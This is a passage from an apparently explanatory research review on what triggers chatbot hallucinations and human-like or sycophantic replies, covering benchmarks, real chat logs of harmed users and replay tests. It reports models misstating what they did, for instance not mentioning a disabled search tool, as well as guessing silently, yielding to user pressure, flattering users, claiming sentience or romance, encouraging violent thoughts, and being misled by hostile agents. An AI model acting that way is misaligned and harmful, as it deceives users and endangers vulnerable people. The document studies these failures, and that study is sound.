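| Right answer | 59.9% | 31.8% |
| Wrong answer | 38.5% | 34.5% |
| Request for clarification, or no answer | 1.7% | 33.7% |

When the models answered, they were wrong 39 percent of the time on full questions and 52 percent on incomplete ones. The share of all questions that got a wrong answer was still slightly lower for incomplete questions, because the models asked for clarification or declined to answer a third of the time. Overall, missing information was therefore not a trigger for wrong answers in these models, but it made the answers they did give less accurate. In the 469 cases where a model answered both versions of a question, 97 answers went from right to wrong when information was missing, and 20 went from wrong to right.

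Counting wrong answers also understates the problem, because a model that names a tribe without knowing which chief the user means is guessing, even if its answer matches the answer key. Only about 6 percent of the answers to incomplete questions stated an assumption or mentioned the missing context. Hedges such as "I think" were only slightly more common in wrong answers to incomplete questions (about 27 percent) than in wrong answers to full ones (22 percent). Someone reading a log may be able to recognize an incomplete question, but can't reliably tell from the reply that the model guessed.

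The effect varied widely by model. Among attempted answers, the error rate rose by 18 percentage points in Gemma 3 27B but by only 3 in Nemotron 3 Super. The system prompt called for accurate and concise answers, which may have made the models less likely to ask questions. The reasoning models also ran at their lowest effort setting. A chatbot with other settings might ask more often.

*What Makes a Good Query?* (2026) covers far more questions but gives weaker evidence about causes. As Sadi and colleagues summarise it, the study analysed 369,837 queries and found more hallucination when a query was underspecified or had deeply nested clauses. Queries with a supporting passage were mostly safe, and the group without one had the highest share of risky queries. But finding an answer in a passage is easier than recalling it, so the difference doesn't show what would happen if a user added a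 passage to the same question.

A missing tool can also lead to unsupported statements. OpenAI gave models a task that normally needs a web search, disabled the search tool, and counted how often the final reply didn't mention that the tool was unavailable. At maximum reasoning effort, GPT-5.6 Sol left this out about ten times as often as GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI released the two models within months of each other, so developers can apparently reduce this behaviour quickly.

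### Rewording the question

If the wording of a question triggers hallucinations, rewriting the question should change the error rate. Cho, Watson and colleagues (2026) tested this in *No One Size Fits All* with QueryBandits, a program that describes each question by 17 yes-or-no features, such as whether it has subordinate clauses or needs specialist knowledge. The program picks one of five ways to rewrite the question, GPT-4o (a model from 2024) answers the rewritten version, and the program learns from the results which rewrite suits which features. In one example, GPT-4o counted 8 integers when the question left the lower bound ambiguous, and correctly counted 9 when the rewrite stated both bounds.

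| Rewrite | Average accuracy on 16 sets of questions |
|---|---|
| None | 68.1% |
| Paraphrase | 68.2% |
| Simplify | 68.2% |
| Resolve vague references | 66.1% |
| Define specialist terms | 65.8% |
| Add detail | 61.9% |
| Chosen by QueryBandits | 76.6% |

Paraphrasing or simplifying every question made almost no difference on average. Adding detail lowered accuracy by 6 points. Some of the largest losses were on multiple-choice sets such as OpenBookQA, where accuracy fell from 73.5 to 55.3 percent. Resolving vague references didn't help either, perhaps because the rewriting model had only the original question and no way to recover what the user had left out.

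The result for QueryBandits is harder to interpret. One of the simpler methods that Cho and colleagues tried scored 75.6 percent even though it ignores the features of the question. Such a method should do no better on average than the best single rewrite, but this one beat every fixed rewrite on all 16 sets. Some other difference between the tests probably raised the scores. The gain of 8.5 points over leaving questions alone is therefore poor evidence that the 17 features trigger hallucinations.

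### Exact details and references

A model has little room to be vague when a user asks for a date, a number or a citation. In the main part of Fan and colleagues' benchmark, every question comes with an instruction to cite sources for factual claims. There are 950 opening questions on law, research, medicine and coding, and a second model plays the user and writes two follow-up questions. A checking program then fetches and reads the cited sources.

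| Hallucination rate | GPT-5.2 Thinking | With web search | Claude Opus 4.5 | With web search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal cases | 33.5% | 35.6% | 44.8% | 33.0% |
| Research questions | 75.3% | 52.6% | 84.0% | 29.6% |
| Medical guidelines | 74.0% | 48.8% | 85.6% | 29.2% |
| Coding | 32.2% | 15.8% | 25.7% | 29.0% |
| Average | 53.8% | 38.2% | 60.0% | 30.2% |

The coding figures are the share of replies that use nonexistent packages or functions. The figures for the other subjects are the share of claims whose cited source was wrong or didn't support the claim. A true statement with the wrong source counts as a hallucination, so the rates don't mean that most of what Opus 4.5 wrote without search was false. The questions were deliberately hard, and both models are about a year old.

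Web search eliminated most wrong references, but many claims still weren't supported by the sources they cited. On research questions, the share of claims with a wrong reference fell from 38.6 to 7.0 percent for Opus 4.5 and from 28.1 to 6.4 percent for GPT-5.2 Thinking. Even with search, the cited source failed to support 29.5 percent of Opus 4.5's claims and 51.6 percent of GPT-5.2's, partly because the models couldn't open PDF files from the links they found. Checking that a cited paper exists won't catch this kind of error. In one of the benchmark's examples, a claim correctly cites the paper that introduced SimpleQA but adds that its questions cover time-sensitive knowledge, when the paper requires answers that don't change over time.

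None of this shows that requesting citations causes hallucinations, because every question asked for citations. Researchers could ask the same questions without that request, but they would then have to check the claims in the replies, because replies without citations can't be checked for wrong ones.

People may also ask for exact details more often than simulated users do. In *Human vs. Agent in Task-Oriented Conversations* (Wang, Geng and colleagues, 2025), 146 people used a chatbot to plan trips, meals, gifts or ways to learn a skill. Human labellers flagged significantly more hallucinations in these 2,124 conversations than in 1,856 conversations in which a language model played the user.

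Wang and colleagues think that people caused more hallucinations than simulated users did by asking for particular things the chatbot couldn't supply, such as a weather forecast or a link to a course. If so, tests with simulated users make chatbots look more reliable than they are. But people may just have noticed more errors. Participants flagged hallucinations in their own conversations, while outside annotators labelled the simulated ones and may have missed errors that a participant would discover, such as a link that doesn't work.

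The simulated users also talked only to GPT models, while the people talked to models from several developers. Replies to people averaged about 1,300 tokens and replies to simulated users about 500, so the replies to people probably contained more claims that could be wrong. There would be much less doubt about the comparison if the same annotators labeled both sets without knowing which was which, and if errors were counted per claim.

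### Pressure from the user

A chatbot can give the right answer and then abandon it when a user insists on a wrong one. *Knowledge After Collapse* (2026) describes two measures of this behavior: the FlipFlop test, which challenges an answer and records whether the model changes it, and SYCON Bench, which records when a model first reverses its position and how often it shifts afterwards.

*Reset Is Not Recovery* (2026) separates the effect of pressure from the effect of merely seeing a wrong answer. Every conversation in this test ended with the same prompt, and only the earlier text differed. Each condition had 7,000 trials across 14 combinations of model and question set.

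| Earlier text | Model followed the wrong answer |
|---|---|
| No mention of the wrong answer | 9.9% |
| Quoted false claim | 15.1% |
| Explicit false mention | 17.9% |
| Neutral mention | 27.7% |
| User pressure | 41.2% |

Pressure from the user raised the rate by 31 points, while a neutral mention of the wrong answer raised it by 18. More than half of the effect could therefore come from the wrong answer appearing in the conversation, rather than from deference to the user. An analyst looking for this trigger in logs should search for earlier mentions of the wrong answer as well as for pressure from the user.

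Under pressure, the models switched to a wrong answer most often, 60.5 percent of the time, when that answer was already fairly plausible to them. But pressure also led them to give answers they would otherwise almost never have given. The average probability of wrong answers of middling plausibility rose from 0.35 percent to about 39 percent.

In a 2026 study in *Scientific Reports*, Jordan Rodriguez and colleagues at the University of Arizona pressured chatbots through repetition alone. They repeated 100 false statements, such as that a square has five sides, up to 50 times in a conversation, Financial Express reports. GPT-3.5 rejected 96 of the statements at first but accepted 18 after 50 repetitions. It switched back and forth between rejecting and accepting the statement in 34 of the 100 sequences. The seven models tested affirmed between about 0.08 percent (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) and 12.3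 percent (GPT-3.5) of the false statements.

All seven models are old, and the results suggest that repeating simple falsehoods had largely stopped working on the better ones by 2024. The rates in *Reset Is Not Recovery* are much higher, probably because a plausible wrong answer to a test question is harder to reject than the claim that a square has five sides. All seven models also gave way more easily on obscure topics, according to Kelley in *Study*, the university's own account. The same account describes DeepSeek-R1 as the most persuadable model under increasingly argumentative prompts, but mostly because the researchers couldn't reliably interpret its sarcastic answers.

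Another experiment removed repeated claims instead of adding them. In *Explaining and interrupting collective misalignment in language model systems* (2026), language model agents scheduled a meeting through shared message boards, where hostile agents falsely claimed that a participant was travelling all week. In 220 cases where an agent had accepted the claim, the researchers asked the agent again.

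With the complete conversation, 58 percent of the answers were false. When the researchers removed the messages their scoring method picked out, the figure fell to 2 percent. Removing the same number of messages at random left 41 percent false. Removing only the most important message left 50 percent false, because other messages repeated its claim. Similarly, if a user makes a false claim several times in a chat log, an analyst who deletes one of those messages and sees little change might wrongly conclude that the claim had no effect.

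### Long conversations

In Fan and colleagues' benchmark, hallucination rates rose over the three turns for the subjects that required citations. Only 3 to 20 percent of the wrong references in the first reply reappeared in later ones, so repeated mistakes seem to explain only part of the rise. The follow-up questions may also have been harder. For coding, the rate fell, apparently because users' requests narrowed from building a whole program to fixing one function. The number of turns is therefore unlikely to be a trigger on its own, at least in conversations this short, and the content of the earlier turns seems to matter more.

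Errors also cluster in AuthenHallu. Ren and colleagues' totals imply that both replies contained a hallucination in 88 conversations and only one did in 75. If errors in the two replies were independent, both replies would have contained one in about 39 conversations. As with clusters of human-like replies, one error may have led to the next, or some conversations may have been about subjects the model handled badly.

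In *LLMs Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025), Laban and colleagues gave models complete instructions in one message or spread the same instructions over several turns. Spreading them out lowered performance by an average of 39 percent across six kinds of task, mainly because results varied more from one run to the next. The models often made assumptions in the early turns, attempted a full answer too soon and then relied on it. The study measured task performance, not how often models hallucinated, but early assumptions treated as settled are much like the unmarked guesses that Sadi and colleagues found after incomplete questions.

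Starting a new conversation can correct some of these errors. The Arizona researchers took false statements that GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 had affirmed after repetition and showed them to the same models in new conversations. The models corrected every statement.

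## What real chat logs show about human-like replies

Most of what researchers know about human-like replies comes from conversations they staged themselves. Two studies from 2026 use messages that real users typed. One examines the chat histories of 19 people who say a chatbot harmed them. The other tests current models on messages that had drawn human-like or flattering replies from ChatGPT. Both can help identify possible triggers, but the researchers picked these conversations because something had gone wrong in them, so such replies are far more common there than in everyday use.

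### The chat histories of 19 users

*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) draws on 391,562 messages from 4,761 conversations. Many of the participants came from a support group for people harmed by chatbots, and some had appeared in widely read news stories about chatbots and delusions. In nine of the logs, the user developed a pseudoscientific theory, such as one about faster-than-light travel, and in nine, the chatbot's supposed sentience was a main theme. One participant died by suicide while messaging the chatbot. Where the model could be identified from the logs, it was mostly GPT-4o.

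The researchers wrote a codebook of 28 behaviours, some for the user and some for the chatbot. An LLM annotator read each message along with the three before it and scored it from 0 to 10 on each code. A message counted as showing a behaviour if it scored at least 7, or at least 9 for some codes. To check the annotator, the researchers took 20 messages per code, half flagged and half random, and three team members rated each one without seeing the annotator's answer.

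| Code | Average share of messages | Flags that most raters confirmed |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot claims or implies that it is sentient | 21.2% | 13 of 14 |
| Chatbot expresses romantic interest | 9.1% | 11 of 12 |
| Chatbot expresses friendship | 10.8% | 1 of 6 |
| Chatbot misstates its abilities | 36.7% | 5 of 14 |
| Chatbot calls the user or their ideas hugely important | 37.5% | 4 of 13 |
| User treats the chatbot as a person | 18.7% | 10 of 13 |
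| User expresses romantic interest | 5.8% | 9 of 12 |
| User shows delusional thinking | 15.5% | 8 of 12 |

Each share is the average of the 19 participants' own rates, so the participant who contributed 121,415 messages, almost a third of the total, counts no more than the others.

Across all codes, the raters agreed with each other at a kappa of 0.61, and the annotator agreed with the majority of them at 0.57. Reliability varied widely between codes. The codes for sentience and romance, which matter most here, are among the most reliable, though 14 flags are too few to measure precision closely. The code for misstated abilities is so unreliable that the true share could be far below 37 percent.

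The most quoted result is that chatbots were sycophantic in more than 70 percent of their messages, but that category is very broad. It includes encouragement such as "You're on the right track" and messages that merely restate what the user said, which a good listener does too. The chatbots' replies to violent thoughts are more serious. Users expressed such thoughts in 82 messages, and the chatbot encouraged the thoughts in 33.3 percent of cases and discouraged violence in 16.7 percent. These percentages are rough because raters confirmed only 3 of 10 flags for each of these two kinds of reply.

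### Claims of feeling as misrepresentation

The annotator's instructions for the sentience code are fairly neutral. The code applies when the chatbot claims or implies that it has mental or emotional states, or that it is conscious or alive. "I love you" and "I wanted this to happen" count, but "I understand what you are saying" doesn't. In the analysis, though, Moore and colleagues call the same code "misrepresents sentience" and classify it as delusional content.

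That step is a judgement, and the count of 21.2 percent doesn't depend on it. Someone who thinks the question of AI feelings is open can accept that the chatbots made these claims without calling them false. The finding that more than 45 percent of all messages show signs of delusion does depend on that judgement, because it counts every claim of feeling as such a sign, along with talk of "awakening" and "emergence".

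The judgement is easier to defend for some claims than for others. A chatbot that says it felt the user's hands is wrong on any view, since it has no body. "What I felt from you was true" is harder to refute, but it is a poor thing to say to someone who is losing touch with reality, whether or not it misrepresents anything. That may be a better reason to count it. The dispute over training chatbots to deny having feelings involves the same uncertainty about whether they have any.

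### What follows a romantic message

All but one of the 19 logs contain repeated claims of sentience by the chatbot, and 15 of the users repeatedly expressed romantic interest in it. To see whether one leads to the other, Moore and colleagues looked at the three messages after each romantic message from a user. If a fraction *p* of messages carries some code, and messages are independent, the chance of seeing the code at least once in the next *K* messages is

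baseline = 1 − (1 − *p*)ᴷ

The researchers compared this with what actually happened. If *n* romantic messages had usable windows and the code appeared in *s* of those windows, their estimate is

(*s* + 2 × baseline)/(*n* + 2)

The added terms pull the estimate towards the baseline when *n* is small and hardly matter when it is large.

According to the summary, after a romantic message the chatbot was 7.4 times more likely to express romantic interest and 3.9 times more likely to claim sentience. These figures are ratios of odds, as a caption in the paper indicates, and can't be ratios of probabilities. The annotator flagged 45,086 chatbot messages as romantic, at least 11.5 percent of the messages, so the baseline chance that at least one of three messages is romantic is at least 31 percent, and 7.4 times that would exceed 100 percent. With a baseline of 31 percent, an odds ratio of 7.4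 means a rise to about 77 percent, or two and a half times the baseline, and with a higher baseline the rise is smaller. By the same reasoning, claims of sentience became at most about twice as likely.

Even a doubling would be a large effect if the romantic message caused it. There are at least three reasons for doubt:

- **The codes overlap.** "I love you" from the chatbot counts both as romantic interest and as a claim to have feelings. Some of the link between romance and sentience is therefore a matter of definition.
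- **The baseline comes from everyone.** Romantic messages come mainly from users in romantic conversations, where the chatbot was probably saying such things already. A fairer baseline would be the same chatbot's messages shortly before, in the same conversation.
- **The chatbot may have gone first.** One user developed romantic feelings after the chatbot, playing a character in a screenplay, produced love letters.

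After a user treated the chatbot as a person, the chatbot was also more likely to claim sentience in the next three messages (odds ratio 2.3). The same doubts apply, but the definitions overlap less here because one code covers the user's messages and the other covers the chatbot's.

### Whether claims of sentience prolong conversations

In the second analysis, Moore and colleagues asked how long a conversation went on after a message with a given code. For each code they fitted

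log(messages remaining) = β₀ + β₁ × (code present) + β₂ × (fraction of the conversation completed) + error

The exponential of β₁ estimates the ratio of messages remaining after a message with the code to messages remaining after one without it, at the same relative position. The ratio was more than 2 for romantic interest from either side and more than 1.5 for claims of sentience. These ratios alone don't show that a chatbot keeps people talking by professing love.

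The regression can't support that because it controls for a message's position as a fraction of the conversation. In a conversation of length *L*, a message at fraction *f* has *L*(1 − *f*) messages after it, so among messages at the same fraction, those with more messages remaining are in longer conversations. The analysis therefore shows that these claims are more common in long conversations, but gives almost no evidence about what happened after them.

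Suppose, for example, that half of all messages come from conversations of 100 messages, where 10 percent of messages contain a claim of sentience, and the other half come from conversations of 1,000 messages, where 30 percent do. The claims are spread evenly from start to finish and have no effect on anyone. In the regression, a message with such a claim would still appear to be followed by about twice as many messages as one without.

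Differences between participants could produce the same pattern. Among those who submitted many conversations, median conversation length ranged from 6 to 196 messages. If the people who had the longest conversations also wanted a companion, romance and length would be correlated without either causing the other. The researchers adjusted their error bars for repeated messages from the same person, but that doesn't remove the differences between participants. They acknowledge that these topics could promote heavy use or result from it.

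The logs also omit some of what shaped the conversations. ChatGPT stores a conversation as a tree, with a new branch each time the user edits a message or asks for another reply, and the researchers kept only one branch of each. If someone regenerated a reply until the chatbot sounded loving, the log may show only the loving version. The researchers also left out hidden system and tool messages.

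### What a sample chosen for harm leaves open

The study shows that widely used chatbots repeatedly made these claims to people in serious trouble. Everyone in the sample had come forward with a bad experience, so we can't use the study to estimate how often chatbots do this in general.

It also can't show that the claims caused the harm, because there is no comparison group. Chatbots may claim sentience just as often to people who chat for hours about science fiction and come away unharmed, in which case the claims alone wouldn't explain what happened to these 19. If such users hardly ever see these claims, the claims would be a much more plausible cause. The histories in InVivoGPT, donated by regular ChatGPT users, might provide the missing comparison if researchers applied the same codebook to people with similar amounts of use.

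Moore and colleagues nevertheless recommend that general-purpose chatbots stop claiming sentience or romantic interest. That may well be good policy, since it has little downside and the possible harm is severe. But the case for it is based more on caution and a close reading of what happened to individual users than on the statistics.

### Testing current models on messages from WildChat

The logs of harmed users come mostly from one old model. *EUDAIMONIA* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) builds a benchmark from the ChatGPT conversations in WildChat to test how newer models respond to real messages.

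The benchmark is based on a code of conduct for chatbots that was developed with psychologists, trust-and-safety staff and attorneys in cases about harm to young users. It tests nine behaviours that the code prohibits by default. Five are plainly human-like: casual speech meant to sound human, saying "we" as if part of humanity, invented personal details, expressions of emotion, and failure to disclose that the chatbot is an AI when a user seems to take it for a person. The other four are flattery, deference, offering itself as a substitute for human company, and hooks that prolong the conversation.

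Finding messages that provoke these behaviours took several steps:

1. An English filter and the removal of duplicates reduced about 3.2 million conversations to 1,442,077.
2. A small model, Qwen3-VL-8B, kept the 560,969 whose opening message looked like casual chat.
3. The same model, then GPT-4o-mini, then Claude Opus 4.6 checked whether ChatGPT's first reply showed one of the behaviours. Only 1,047 messages passed all three.
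4. The researchers removed near-duplicates and misclassified messages, which left 322.
5. Three models from 2024 and 2025 answered the 322 messages. Every behaviour that any of them showed became a *check* for that message, for 960 checks in all.

The researchers then had language models rewrite other WildChat messages to make the behaviours more likely. They kept a rewrite only if a model's reply to it showed the intended behaviour and the wording seemed natural. This added 647 messages and 2,187 checks, so about two-thirds of the benchmark's 969 messages are model-rewritten versions of what users typed.

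Seven annotators picked the real message over the rewrite only 29 percent of the time, when guessing would give 50 percent. Huang and colleagues argue from this that people can't tell the two apart, but a score so far below chance suggests that the rewrites do look different and that people take the difference for a sign of a human author. The rewrites still seem to work as test material, since models rank similarly on both halves.

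### Results for 26 models

Each model answered each opening message once, and Claude Opus 4.6 judged the replies. The table shows the share of checks that selected models failed. In the last column, a model failed a check if any of its replies in a longer conversation showed the behaviour.

| Model | Opening messages | Longer conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.7 (September 2026) | 13.8% | 20.1% |
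| GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | 19.2% | 24.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 27.2% | 33.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (September 2026) | 28.6% | 42.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 30.8% | 64.7% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (September 2026) | 33.6% | 47.3% |
| GPT-4o | 39.9% | 37.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 57.2% | 62.6% |
| Grok 3 | 67.3% | not tested |

The fall from Grok 3 to Grok 4.7 took 19 months. The opening messages became public in May 2026, so a developer could have trained on them, but Grok 4.7 and GPT-6 Astra also did best on the longer conversations, which Huang and colleagues have kept private. Both this fall and OpenAI's sycophantic GPT-4o update suggest that how a chatbot talks depends heavily on what its developer does, so the same user message can trigger a human-like reply in one version and not in the next.

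About 43 percent of the checks concern flattery, deference or hooks, so the separate results are more informative about human-like replies than the overall rate. Failing to disclose being an AI was one of the two most common failures, at 63 percent across all models, and even Grok 4.7 failed 53.1 percent of those checks. However, a reply can fail to disclose this without claiming anything human. Invented personal details have become much rarer in some models. Claude Opus 4.6 invented them in only 4.9 percent of the relevant checks, and Opus 5.5 did so even less often.

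Extended thinking didn't help Claude Opus 4.6, which failed 30.8 percent of checks without it and between 30.9 and 31.6 percent with three different thinking budgets. With the largest budget, it disclosed that it was an AI somewhat less often. This is good evidence about one model, though the thinking versions also ran at a higher temperature, and a general rule would need tests on other companies' models. The result fits the view that these replies reflect the character a model has learned to play, since more reasoning wouldn't correct a reply that is consistent with that character.

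As judges, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro ranked the models in nearly the same order as Claude Opus 4.6 did. But GPT-5.4 found hooks in 79.3 percent of the relevant replies and Claude Opus 4.6 in 49.3 percent, so the rate for that behaviour depends mostly on which model is judging.

### Longer conversations and small changes in wording

The longer set contains 229 conversations of two to five turns. Each model receives the real conversation up to each user message and writes a reply, so every model responds to the same history. All 15 models tested on both opening messages and longer conversations failed at least one check in a larger share of the conversations.

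This doesn't prove that chatbots become more human-like as they talk, because the researchers included only conversations in which ChatGPT's first reply was clean and a later one wasn't. A model also gets several chances to fail each check. The earlier replies in the history are ChatGPT's, which may push other models towards its tone. That could partly explain why Claude Opus 4.6 did so much worse here while GPT-4o did slightly better, though the mix of behaviours is different too.

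Huang and colleagues also had a language model play the user and continue 270 conversations for three more exchanges. When the first reply had shown a human-like behaviour, the behaviour appeared again at least once in 82.4 percent of cases, compared with 45.9 percent when the first reply had not shown it. An early human-like reply is therefore a useful warning sign, but it may not cause the later ones, because some messages and models produce more of these replies from the start. In the conversations where the first reply showed the behaviour, the rate stayed at 67 to 69 percent in each later turn. If every such reply made the next one more likely, the rate would probably have risen.

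In a smaller test directly relevant to triggers, the researchers paraphrased 18 real messages in three ways each, keeping the meaning, and compared the verdicts on six models' replies. The verdict changed in 71 of 324 comparisons, or 21.9 percent. Of those changes, 35 added a behaviour and 36 removed one, a near-even split that chance alone would tend to produce. The researchers didn't report how often the verdict changes when a model answers the identical message twice, so we can't tell how much of the 21.9 percent comes from the wording.

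### How common these replies are in ordinary use

The benchmark's messages were selected because they had already set off this behaviour in some model, so a rate of 20 percent doesn't mean that a chatbot behaves this way in a fifth of its conversations.

The filtering gives a better idea of how common these replies are. Of the 560,969 casual openings, 1,047 drew a confirmed reply of one of the nine kinds, or about 1 in 540. The true rate was surely higher, because the small model used for the first pass must have missed cases. The figure also covers only first replies from ChatGPT. Even so, it suggests that most casual messages don't lead to replies the code prohibits.

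Companies can study ordinary conversations directly. For a study of emotional use, Anthropic randomly sampled 4,459,238 Claude conversations from the spring of 2025 and classed 2.9 percent as emotional. Companionship and role-play together made up less than half a percent. In *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab analysed more than 3 million ChatGPT conversations and found that a small number of users accounted for a disproportionate share of the emotional ones. An average over all conversations can therefore look reassuring even if a few people have emotional conversations every day.

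Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) analysed about 639,000 conversations from March and April 2026, roughly 6 percent of which sought personal guidance. A classifier found sycophancy in 9 percent of those guidance conversations, but in 25 percent of those about relationships and 38 percent of those about spirituality. Claude was also sycophantic in 18 percent of guidance conversations where the user pushed back, compared with 9 percent where the user didn't. The classifier labelled whole conversations, so these figures don't show whether the pushback or the sycophancy came first, and relationship conversations contain more pushback anyway.

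Severe cases are much rarer. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) examined 1.5 million Claude conversations for signs that the chatbot might distort a user's beliefs, values or actions. According to BOOM's *Anthropic Paper Flags 'Disempowerment' Risks in Real-World AI Chats*, the study found signs of distorted beliefs in about 1 in 1,300 conversations and of distorted actions in about 1 in 6,000. The rates were substantially higher in conversations about relationships and lifestyle. At 1 in 1,300, a service with a million conversations a day would have about 770 with signs of distorted beliefs. Users may not complain, since The Decoder reports that those affected at first rated such conversations positively.

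None of these figures measures how often chatbots in everyday use claim feelings, a body or a human past. Sycophancy and distorted beliefs often accompany such claims in the logs of harmed users, but Claude can flatter someone without pretending to be human. The companies could count these claims directly with the tools they already use.

Researchers would have to word the question carefully. Outside researchers recently ran their own studies on Claude conversations through Anthropic's Clio, since renamed Anthropic Insights. *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (Anthropic, 2026) warns that if a question requires the model to name a problem in every conversation, it will find one, however small. A question such as "How did the chatbot present itself as human?" would make human-like replies look universal unless the model were allowed to answer "it didn't."

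One of those outside studies, by a laboratory at Oxford, covers about 250,000 conversations. Anthropic reports that, in the study's early results, warmth from Claude and positive feelings in users tend to appear together. Users' good moods may make Claude warmer, Claude's warmth may improve their moods, or easy, pleasant subjects may produce both.

### Candidate triggers

A feature of the conversation is a stronger candidate for a trigger if it appears in both real logs and staged conversations, because the two kinds of evidence have different weaknesses. The staged evidence comes mainly from Lu and colleagues, who measured movement along the Assistant Axis, and from Ibrahim and colleagues' AnthroBench.

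| Candidate | Evidence from real messages | Evidence from staged conversations | Another possible explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user treats the chatbot as a person or asks about its inner life | Claims of sentience are more likely soon afterwards (Moore and colleagues) | Such messages came before the least Assistant-like replies | The chatbot may have raised the subject first |
| The user talks about emotions or relationships | More sycophancy when the subject is relationships (Anthropic) | Models drifted in therapy-like talks, and AnthroBench scores were highest for friendship and life coaching | Personal conversations differ from others in many ways |
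| The chatbot has already given a human-like reply | An early violation predicts later ones (Huang and colleagues, with a simulated user) | Human-like replies cluster in AnthroBench | Some subjects and models produce more throughout |
| The conversation is long | Claims of sentience and romance are more common in long ones (Moore and colleagues) | Many behaviours first appeared after the first turn | More turns give more chances, and attached users write more |

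Treating the chatbot as a person is probably the strongest candidate trigger. The link appears both in the logs of harmed users and in simulated conversations with quite different models. It also has an obvious explanation, since a question such as "What do you feel when we talk?" calls for a first-person answer, and human writing is full of such answers.

Emotional conversation ranks close behind, but it combines several features. A message about a divorce may mention sadness, ask for reassurance and give only one side of the story. Any of these could affect the reply, and existing studies don't separate them. The evidence from ordinary chats also concerns sycophancy rather than chatbots' claims to be human.

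Role-play is easy to overlook as a trigger because most codebooks exclude it. One of the 19 users began by writing a screenplay with the chatbot and fell in love with a recurring character. Another had the chatbot speak as a prophet and eventually identified it with one of the mystical beings in their texts. A user who asks for a character and knows it is one has got what they wanted, and Huang and colleagues' code allows for that. But an annotator that reads only the last three messages will miss a request made hundreds of messages earlier.

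Conversation length is the weakest of the candidate triggers. In Kwok and colleagues' experiment, earlier turns seldom detectably changed the reply, and researchers can't use the logs to separate the effect of the number of turns from the effect of what people say in them. A short conversation that opens with "Are you lonely?" might produce a claim of love at once, even if a long one about a spreadsheet never does.

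## Testing whether a pattern in the logs is a cause

A chatbot can claim to have feelings unusually often after affectionate messages even if the affection has no effect on it. A trigger makes a behaviour more likely when everything else stays the same, but in a log many things usually change at once. The most direct way to check for a trigger is a *replay test*, in which researchers give a logged conversation to a model again with one part changed and compare the replies.

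### How a log can mislead

Users choose what they talk about. If students do their maths homework at night, a chatbot that is weak at maths will seem to hallucinate more after dark, although the hour has no effect on it.

Users also react to what the chatbot has already written. Suppose a chatbot writes that it missed the user, the user answers "I missed you too", and the chatbot then claims to be happy. An analyst who reads only the last two messages would attribute that claim to the user's affection, but the chatbot expressed affection first. The correlations that Moore and colleagues found between romantic messages and claims of sentience have this problem.

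Long conversations give every event more chances to happen. A chatbot's claims to have a body will therefore correlate with anything else that builds up, such as how many times the user says thank you.

Two users of the same product may also have different system prompts or model versions. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a "Nerdy" personality that ChatGPT used to offer, with a system prompt that asked for playful language. Replies using this personality made up 2.5 percent of ChatGPT's replies but contained 66.7 percent of all mentions of goblins, nearly 80 times as many per reply as ChatGPT's other replies. Someone whose logs omitted the personality setting might have concluded that nerdy questions caused the mentions of goblins.

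Analysts can reduce these problems by comparing conversations of similar length, on similar subjects, with the same model. But they can match conversations only on what the log records.

### How a replay test works

For a behaviour *B*, a replay test estimates

effect = average over conversations of [P(*B* | history, original message) − P(*B* | history, edited message)]

The procedure has six steps:

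1. Choose logged messages that contain the feature, without regard to how the chatbot replied.
2. Keep everything before the message as it was.
3. Write a second version of the message that removes or rewords the feature and changes nothing else.
4. Have the same model, with the same settings, write many replies to each version.
5. Shuffle the replies and label them without knowing which version each one answers.
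6. Calculate the difference within each conversation, then average the differences.

The rule in step 1 matters because a message that drew a bad reply will often draw a better one next time, even if nobody edits it. Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior*, started from bad replies but avoided this problem. They had a language model play users with conditions such as psychosis or depression, and found the first reply in each conversation that a judge model scored at least 7 out of 10 for concerning behaviour. They then regenerated that reply twice, once after the original user message and once after a calmer rewrite. The replies to the calmer version were less concerning. Since both replies were new, the difference can't be explained by the original reply being bad by chance.

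The result still applies only to moments when a conversation was already going wrong. A calmer rewrite also changes several things at once, including the user's tone, beliefs and plans, so the test doesn't identify which of them mattered.

The conversation history has to stay because many messages mean little without it. In *Beyond the Final Prompt*, Tannenbaum (2026) had GPT-5.4 mini answer the final message in each of 180 real conversations, with and without the earlier turns. In 44.7 percent of cases, a judge model that wasn't told which answer was which found a difference that could change what the user did. When GPT-5.4 mini got a summary of the earlier turns instead, its answer differed from the full-history answer in 30.8 percent of cases.

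The model wrote only one answer per condition, so each of these figures includes some chance variation. Two answers to the same full conversation would sometimes differ, and the study doesn't measure how often. The 14-point gap between the figures is better evidence that history matters, since chance should affect both comparisons about equally. Chance variation is also the reason for the many replies in step 4.

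### Changing one feature of a message

The cleanest replay so far is in *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (2026), a study of people learning the board game Othello who could ask a chatbot coach for help. Some proposed a move and asked about it ("Would a7 be a good move now?"), while others asked for the answer ("What would be a good move now?"). The researchers used a language model to turn messages of one type into the other, kept the board and the rest of the conversation the same, and checked whether the coach simply named the best move.

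| Coach | User proposes a move | Same message, now asking for the answer | Change (points) | Ratio of the odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 15% | 33% | +18 | about 3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 33% | 88% | +55 | about 15 |
| GPT-5.5 | 46% | 94% | +48 | about 18 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 3% | 28% | +25 | about 13 |

The last column compares the odds, *p*/(1 − *p*), before and after the rewrite. The effect on Gemma is less than half the effect on GPT-5.4 in percentage points, but the two effects are similar in odds. Percentage points are better for showing how many replies would change, while odds are fairer for comparing models that start from very different rates. The odds ratio for Gemma is very uncertain because its starting rate of 3 percent comes from one reply out of 40.

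A small change in wording caused a large change in these replies, partly because the coach's system prompt contained instructions to help participants reason but allowed answers "when requested". The same edit might have much less effect with a different system prompt.

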